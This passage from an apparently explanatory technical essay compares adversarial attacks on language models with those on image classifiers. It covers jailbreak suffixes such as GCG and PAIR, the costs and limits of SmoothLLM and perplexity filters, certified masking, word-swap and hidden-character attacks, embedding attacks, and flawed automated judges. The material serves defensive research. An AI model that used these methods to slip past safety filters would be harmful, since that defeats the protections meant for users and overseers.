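Running the model on $N$ randomly changed copies of each prompt multiplies the number of model calls by $N$. Running time rises more slowly because a GPU can process copies together. On Vicuna with insertions, two copies took 3.5 seconds per prompt and ten took 4.2. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 calls to build one suffix, compared with at most about 20 for the defence. But the defence adds calls to every user's prompt, not only to attacks. With ten copies, the nine extra calls per prompt add up to more than the attacker's calls once a service receives more than about 28,000 ordinary prompts per attack.

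The defence also reduces accuracy. With 5% noise and 20 copies, Llama2's PIQA score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps. A variant of the defence avoids most of this loss by using the noisy copies only to detect an attack. If at least one copy produces a harmless response, the model answers the original prompt. This variant matched the undefended models on an instruction-following test, and it blocked GCG and PAIR about as well as the standard version.

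A perplexity filter works just as well as SmoothLLM against GCG alone, and it needs less compute. It rejects prompts with an unusually high negative log-likelihood (NLL), which takes one pass through a model to calculate. The table compares average success rates in per cent over four models, where SmoothLLM uses ten copies of each prompt and 5% noise.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.75 | 53 |
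| Removing words not in a dictionary | 3.75 | 53 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5 | 35.75 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.75 | 21.25 |

The advantage of smoothing lies in its effect on prose attacks, where it is also far from complete.

Robey and colleagues calculate how often the defence should succeed if a suffix works until $k$ of its characters have changed and always fails after that. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that noise changes at least $k$ characters of the suffix in one copy. The defence fails if the number of copies in which this happens, $j$, is less than half of $N$:

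$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{j=0}^{\lceil N/2\rceil-1} \binom{N}{j}\,\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

For a prompt of 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, a defence that uses ten copies and 5% swaps selects eight characters per copy. If $k = 2$, then $\alpha$ is 0.99 and the defence fails about once in a billion attempts. If $k = 5$, then $\alpha$ is only 0.51 and the defence succeeds 66% of the time. If $k = 8$, it almost never succeeds. The result guarantees the defence only for suffixes whose $k$ is known, and an attacker can search for suffixes with a higher $k$.

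To test whether an attacker could adapt to SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues ran GCG against a differentiable stand-in for the defended model. The resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. However, the stand-in added noise to tokens instead of characters, so a search better matched to the real defence might have found stronger ones. In October 2025, researchers reported that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most published defences. The abstract of the 2025 journal version of *SmoothLLM* describes "improved robustness", where the preprint had claimed the best results so far.

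Other versions of smoothing vary the copies in different ways. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, a 2024 preprint by Ji, Hou and colleagues, uses transformations that preserve the meaning of a prompt. These can destroy the exact wording that a suffix depends on while leaving an ordinary question answerable. In tests on three models and three attacks, Ji, Hou and colleagues report that their method balanced robustness and normal performance better than the other defences they compared. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the results for each output token.

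### A guarantee from random masking

Random masking is a different kind of noise that gives a guarantee for every possible edit up to a set limit. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a film review of $n$ words is positive. Random masking keeps $k$ randomly chosen words and hides the rest. The classifier labels each masked copy, and the final answer is the label given to the largest share of all possible copies.

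Now let an adversary replace $r$ of the words. A masked copy that shows none of the replaced words is identical to the corresponding copy of the original review, so its label cannot change. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the visible words, and $\binom{n-r}{k}$ of them avoid all $r$ replaced words. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

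In the worst case, all these copies had the majority label before the attack and lose it afterwards. If the label's original share was $p_A$, its new share is at least $p_A - \Delta$. The answer is certain to stay the same if

$$p_A - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For a review of 50 words with five visible and a majority of 95%, the guarantee requires $\Delta$ to be less than 0.45. With five replaced words, $\Delta$ is $1 - 1{,}221{,}759/2{,}118{,}760$, or about 0.42, so the majority label keeps at least 53% of the copies. With six, $\Delta$ is about 0.49, so the argument can no longer rule out a successful attack, though the attack might still fail.

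The guarantee holds regardless of how the adversary chose the words or how fragile they are. But it requires the classifier to decide from only five words in fifty and to give the same answer in 95% of cases. The next table shows how the guarantee changes with the number of visible words if the majority stays at 95%.

| Visible words out of 50 | Replaced words covered | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.44 |
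| 2 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0 | – |

In practice the majority would not stay at 95%, because a classifier given only one or two words will often be wrong. Five words may be enough for a film review, which can contain many telling words, but not for a maths problem. If the answer depends on one number, that number is hidden in 90% of the copies with five visible words.

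The table also shows why SmoothLLM has to assume that adversarial prompts are fragile. Its noise leaves about 95% of the characters in place, so nearly every copy still contains part of any change an adversary made. SmoothLLM therefore can't get a guarantee by counting the copies that contain none of the change.

A defender also can't run all 2.1 million masked copies, so they have to draw a random sample and allow for sampling error. If 95 of 100 sampled copies agree, the true share is above about 90% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee covers four replaced words instead of five. If 950 of 1,000 agree, the lower limit rises to about 94% and the guarantee covers five words again. Sampling 1,000 copies takes a hundred times as many model calls as SmoothLLM makes with ten copies.

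A suffix like those in Howe and colleagues' tests exceeds this budget. A 40-word email with ten added words can be treated as a 50-word text in which the adversary controls the last ten. With five visible words, $\Delta$ is 0.69, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. With three, $\Delta$ is 0.496, and the classifier would have to give the same label to more than 99.6% of the copies for a guarantee.

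*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) extends guarantees of this type to random noise in general. It treats the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items under a weight limit. Each possible noisy copy is an item, with a weight equal to the probability of drawing it from the clean prompt and a value equal to the probability of drawing it from the altered prompt. The lowest total value of items with a combined weight of $p_A$ is the smallest share the majority answer can have after the attack.

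For masking, the altered prompt can never produce copies that show an original word at an altered position, so these copies, with a combined weight of $\Delta$, add nothing to the total being minimised. Every other copy adds exactly its weight, so the minimum is $p_A - \Delta$, as before. The same calculation works for noise that replaces words instead of hiding them, where the simple count of untouched copies doesn't apply.

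The study puts an upper bound on the worst-case robustness of defences without randomness by attacking them with stronger white-box methods. For most of these defences, the attacks found a damaging input in almost every case, so their worst-case robustness was nearly 0%.

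## Where the comparison between text and images fails

Researchers developed gradient attacks, adversarial training and smoothing on images and then applied them to text. With images, they could rely on three facts that do not hold in general for prompts: a pixel can change by an amount too small to see, a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, and a classifier's label is either right or wrong.

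### No small steps

An adversary who wants a less visible change to an image can halve $\epsilon$, and then halve it again. Text has a smallest step. In a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000, any of 49,999 other tokens can replace each token, so the prompt has

$$20 \times 49{,}999 = 999{,}980$$

single-token neighbours, or about a million. Each lies a finite distance away in embedding space, and nobody can type anything in between.

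The $\sqrt{d}$ gap for images comes from adding up many small contributions that all point the same way. A single replacement makes only one contribution, so the adversary can only pick the most damaging of a million options. If the effects of replacements follow a bell curve, the best of a million lies about 4.9 standard deviations from the average. In the 224-by-224 picture example, following the gradient signs produced an effect of 388 standard deviations.

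The gap between random and adversarial changes returns in a weaker form when the adversary can replace several tokens. In the simple additive model of a spam suffix, the most damaging $k$ tokens shift the score about $4.2\sqrt{k}$ times as far as $k$ random tokens typically do, or about 19 times as far for 20 tokens. This ratio still grows with the square root of the number of tokens replaced, but a prompt has only tens or hundreds of tokens, while the picture has 150,528 values. The bell curve may also underestimate the effect of the worst token. Replacing "week" with "weak" made 6 of 14 models answer wrongly, so a single replacement can have a far larger effect than a typical one.

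At 1,000 prompts per second, a tester can check all million single replacements in 17 minutes and find out whether any of them changes the output. No one could do this for the picture, because even if each value can only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the number of possible pictures has about 72,000 digits. Checking every prompt also becomes impractical with double replacements. There are about 475 billion of them, which would take 15 years to check at the same speed.

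To make more than one replacement, testers have to search. The gradient guides this search less well than it does for pixels because its estimates are less accurate for larger changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of search "extremely inefficient and close to random search" in *Position*. They also point out that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed humans, whereas human experts still find the strongest attacks on language models.

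The description "close to random search" is too strong for some targets, such as the search systems on which Su and colleagues found gradients very useful. It fits some newer chat models better. GCG rarely succeeded on Qwen3-4B, for example, although that could also mean that the model is harder to attack by any method.

### Edits that change the meaning

Unlike a limit on pixel changes, a limit on word changes does not ensure that the correct answer stays the same. For example, replacing one digit in a maths problem changes the right answer, so a model that then answers differently has made no mistake.

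Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, illustrate how one word can change a text's meaning with the example of comparing someone to "a winter's day" instead of a summer's. They tested two published attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, as many human readers probably would have.

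Morris and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that edits made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4, or "agree". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Human judges could tell TextFooler's altered sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

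They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. The original accepts a new word if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to that of the old one. The stricter version requires 0.9, sets a similar limit for the whole sentence and rejects edits that add grammar errors. The table compares the two versions against BERT. In the last two datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and people did not rate the edits to these datasets.

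| Texts | Meaning kept, original | Meaning kept, stricter | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the original successes therefore depended on edits that the stricter limits reject. The low rates do not measure worst-case robustness, though, because the limits compare vectors. That is only a rough substitute for human judgement, so the limits must also reject some swaps that people would accept. Under the strict limits, switching to GeneticAttack's better search raised the success rate on film-review sentences only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and it raised the number of queries per sentence from 27 to about 4,400.

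*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, included its own human evaluation. For 100 sentences per task, two judges rated the altered version as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object to such questions because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

The best defence of these attacks is that a sentiment classifier only has to get the sentiment right. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed original and altered reviews to 378 people and asked whether each was positive or negative. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts, which came from nine attacks. For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, so many of those reviews no longer had a clear sentiment.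 For four others it was between 84.2% and 87.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the originals.

TextFooler was one of those four, with 85.9%. This doesn't contradict its poor score for meaning, because a review can lose much of its content and still be recognisably positive. The label is the better test for deciding whether a classifier made a mistake. But an image attack meets a much stricter standard, because a viewer can't see that anything has changed, whereas participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered.

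Better algorithms may not make these attacks less awkward to read. In an experiment reported in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote their own word-level attacks, and other participants compared these with the output of four algorithms, including TextFooler. Under similar constraints, the algorithms' texts were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones. Much of the awkwardness seems to come from the task itself, which is to fool a classifier by swapping words.

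### Look-alike characters

Some edits to text are invisible. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on a screen but have different numbers in Unicode, so a tokenizer treats them as different characters. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested such look-alikes in *Bad Characters*, along with three other kinds of hidden edit. One inserts characters that print nothing. Another uses control characters to display text in a different order from the stored order. The third adds a character followed by a backspace, which removes the character from the screen but not from the model's input.

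Each attack could make between one and five hidden edits to a text, chosen with differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs. The search starts with 32 random sets of edits, combines them over up to ten rounds and keeps the ones that work best. For an English–French translation model, it looked for the edits that changed the translation most and took about seven minutes per sentence. Across five tasks and eight models, including commercial ones, a single edit could significantly reduce performance, and three could make most of the models useless.

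Zhuo and colleagues made far more edits in their tests. They inserted a random invisible character after every visible one, and DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of maths problems. Selection probably explains part of the difference, but the models of 2021 were also much worse at processing text. Some had no token for an unusual character and replaced it, or the whole word around it, with a placeholder for unknown text.

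Hidden characters are the closest text equivalent of an invisible change to an image, which people miss because every number in it is small. People miss a look-alike letter because fonts draw it like the usual one, even though the model may receive entirely different tokens. A defender can use software to delete invisible characters and replace look-alikes with the usual letters, using lists that the Unicode Consortium publishes. If the software catches every hidden edit, the model receives exactly the original text. No such list exists for pixels, because every brightness value is a normal one.

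Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Persian spelling needs one of the invisible characters, and Russian uses Cyrillic letters, so a filter can't ban them all.

Newer models can recognise many look-alikes without a filter. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models can work out which character a look-alike stands for, but not always. The researchers asked models about individual characters, then altered exam questions with the ones the models failed to recognise. Gemini, for example, did not recognise one version of the digit "7" that humans read easily. A model that fails to identify a character in isolation may still read it correctly in a question, where the context can help.

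### Outputs without a correct label

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image is small and the label is wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that both conditions fail for chat models. The limit on the change keeps the correct label the same, since replacing a cat with a dog should change the label. But developers who want a model never to produce a certain kind of output, whatever the prompt, have no such reason to limit the edits. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything, which leaves no common limit on edits under which to compare two attacks.

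Attacks on language models also lack the clear test of success that a wrong label provides in image classification. Someone has to judge whether a free-form answer is harmful or unhelpful, and researchers often use a second language model to do this. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless, and that attackers can fool the judge itself. They add that a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

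A judge's mistakes also distort a worst-case test more than an average-case one. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of good summaries as bad, and a summariser's output stays good after every edit. A tester who tries one random edit per article will measure a failure rate of about 1%, close to the true rate of zero. A tester who tries up to 100 edits per article, stopping at the first summary marked bad, will report failures on about 63% of the articles if the judge's mistakes are independent. To avoid reporting these false failures, the tester needs a human or a different judge to check the summaries marked bad.

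Companies update commercial language models without notice, so a researcher can't always repeat an attack on the same version, whereas the networks from the image experiments are files that anyone can keep and test again.

The problem is limited because many prompts have answers that a program can check. A maths problem has one right number, and an email is either spam or not. When an assistant acts on a user's behalf, a tester can check whether it sent an email that it shouldn't have. Judges can also make a measurement more reliable. In Hua and colleagues' tests, a judge removed most of the spread in accuracy that rigid scoring had produced. The comparison with images fails mainly where researchers study general qualities such as safety or helpfulness.

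### Small steps inside the model

After the lookup, a prompt is a list of continuous numbers that can change by any amount. Ciosek and colleagues distinguish attacks on these embeddings from attacks on the tokens. The fast gradient sign method works on embeddings exactly as it does on pixels, and the $\sqrt{d}$ argument also applies. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, so a 20-token prompt has 15,360. If the model were linear, following the gradient signs could shift its score up to 124 times as far as random signs of the same size.

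Ciosek and colleagues attacked the embeddings of safety-trained chat models. On Qwen3-4B, a single gradient step succeeded in 12.6% of cases and ten steps in 35.6%, compared with 5.0% for GCG restricted to real tokens. The budgets are not comparable, but we would expect a higher rate when the attacker can use every point in the embedding space.

Another test used a simple formula to approximate the gradient's direction from the model's internal state, without computing the gradient itself. One step in this approximate direction succeeded in 6.8% of cases, about half the rate for the exact gradient. Ten steps did no better, at 3.9%, so repeated steps helped only when the direction was accurate.

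In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) used DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to turn each Amazon review into a single vector. They then trained a classifier to sort these vectors into 12 classes, one for each combination of four languages and three star ratings. The attacks changed the vectors and left the reviews unchanged. Under the fast gradient sign method, the classifier scored 27.3% with a step of 0.005 and 8.9% with a step of 0.01. If these scores are accuracies and the classes are equally large, the second is hardly better than guessing (8.3%).

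Two stronger methods from image research used other budgets. APGD, a refined version of projected gradient descent, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.5% in one setting and 31.2% in another. Square, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced it to 36.3%. If Square had the same budget as the first APGD setting, a random search did about as much damage as a gradient attack. That would be less surprising here than for a photograph, because the vector has only 768 numbers. None of these attacks is plain random noise, which doesn't build on earlier changes that worked, so the results don't measure the 28-fold gap ($\sqrt{768}$) between random noise and a gradient attack that a linear score would allow.

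Gabrielli and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier in which the gradient for each class had to point from the review's vector towards that of another review from that class. This raised the two scores under the fast gradient sign method to 43.5% and 25.7%. It may have helped because an attacker who follows such a gradient has to move the vector towards real reviews of another class, which takes a longer step than exploiting an arbitrary direction. Another version, whose gradients were trained to reproduce the input, was slightly less robust than the classifier with ordinary training.

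The trouble with all these attacks is that most altered vectors correspond to no text. Let $\delta$ be the distance from a token's embedding $e$ to the nearest embedding of any other token, and suppose an attack moves $e$ by a distance $r$ to a new point $e'$. For every other token's embedding $e_{\text{other}}$,

$$\|e' - e_{\text{other}}\| \;\geq\; \delta - r$$

If an attacker moves a token's embedding by a distance $r$, and every other token's embedding is at least $\delta$ from the original, then the altered vector is at least $\delta - r$ from every other token. When $r$ is less than half of $\delta$, that distance is larger than $r$, so the original token is still the closest one. An attacker who rounds each altered vector to the nearest token therefore gets the original prompt back. Changes this small are useless to someone who can only send text. Only someone who runs the model can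 apply them, and that person could also change its weights.

Embedding attacks can still be informative about text if the budget is large enough to reach other tokens. If no point within a distance $R$ of a token's embedding changes the output, then no replacement token within that distance can change it either. But if an attack does find a damaging point, there may be no token near it, so a test in embedding space can make a model look much more fragile than it is against typed text.

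### Lessons that hold for both

The distinction between average-case and worst-case robustness applies to every kind of input. Rando and colleagues believe that developers may have made progress on average-case failures of language models but have "barely improved" their worst-case security.

Researchers also learned from images that a defence must withstand attackers who know how it works. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini argues that stopping existing attacks is no achievement. He counted over 200 papers on defences at the time, and well over half already presented a defence that stopped existing attacks. Text defences have the same problem. Perplexity filters stop the strange suffixes that GCG produces, but newer attacks optimise for fluent wording to get past them, as Gabrielli and colleagues note.

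Training on attacks helps against similar attacks in both fields, as Goodfellow and colleagues found for images and Howe and colleagues found for spam. In one experiment, though, Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's altered sentences to a training set of 9,595, retrained BERT and attacked it again, and found no significant change in robustness. This is probably because they generated the altered sentences only once, against the old model. The other two teams kept attacking the model as it learned, so their examples targeted its current weaknesses.

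There is also a good case for using the analogy to guide research. Small pixel changes were never a realistic threat, but they gave researchers a precise problem for comparing attacks and defences. Rando and colleagues suggest similar problems for language models, such as attacks limited to a fixed number of added tokens or to small changes in a sentence. Howe and colleagues' ten-token suffixes and the guarantee from random masking already rely on such limits.

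Others reply that the field has outgrown such exercises and should study real attackers, who don't limit how much they change an input. That is right for someone who has to protect a product. But researchers who want to know whether a defence works need a problem with a clear answer. Rando and colleagues see little hope for the vaguer problems if the precise ones remain unsolved, and even the pixel problem is still open after more than a decade.
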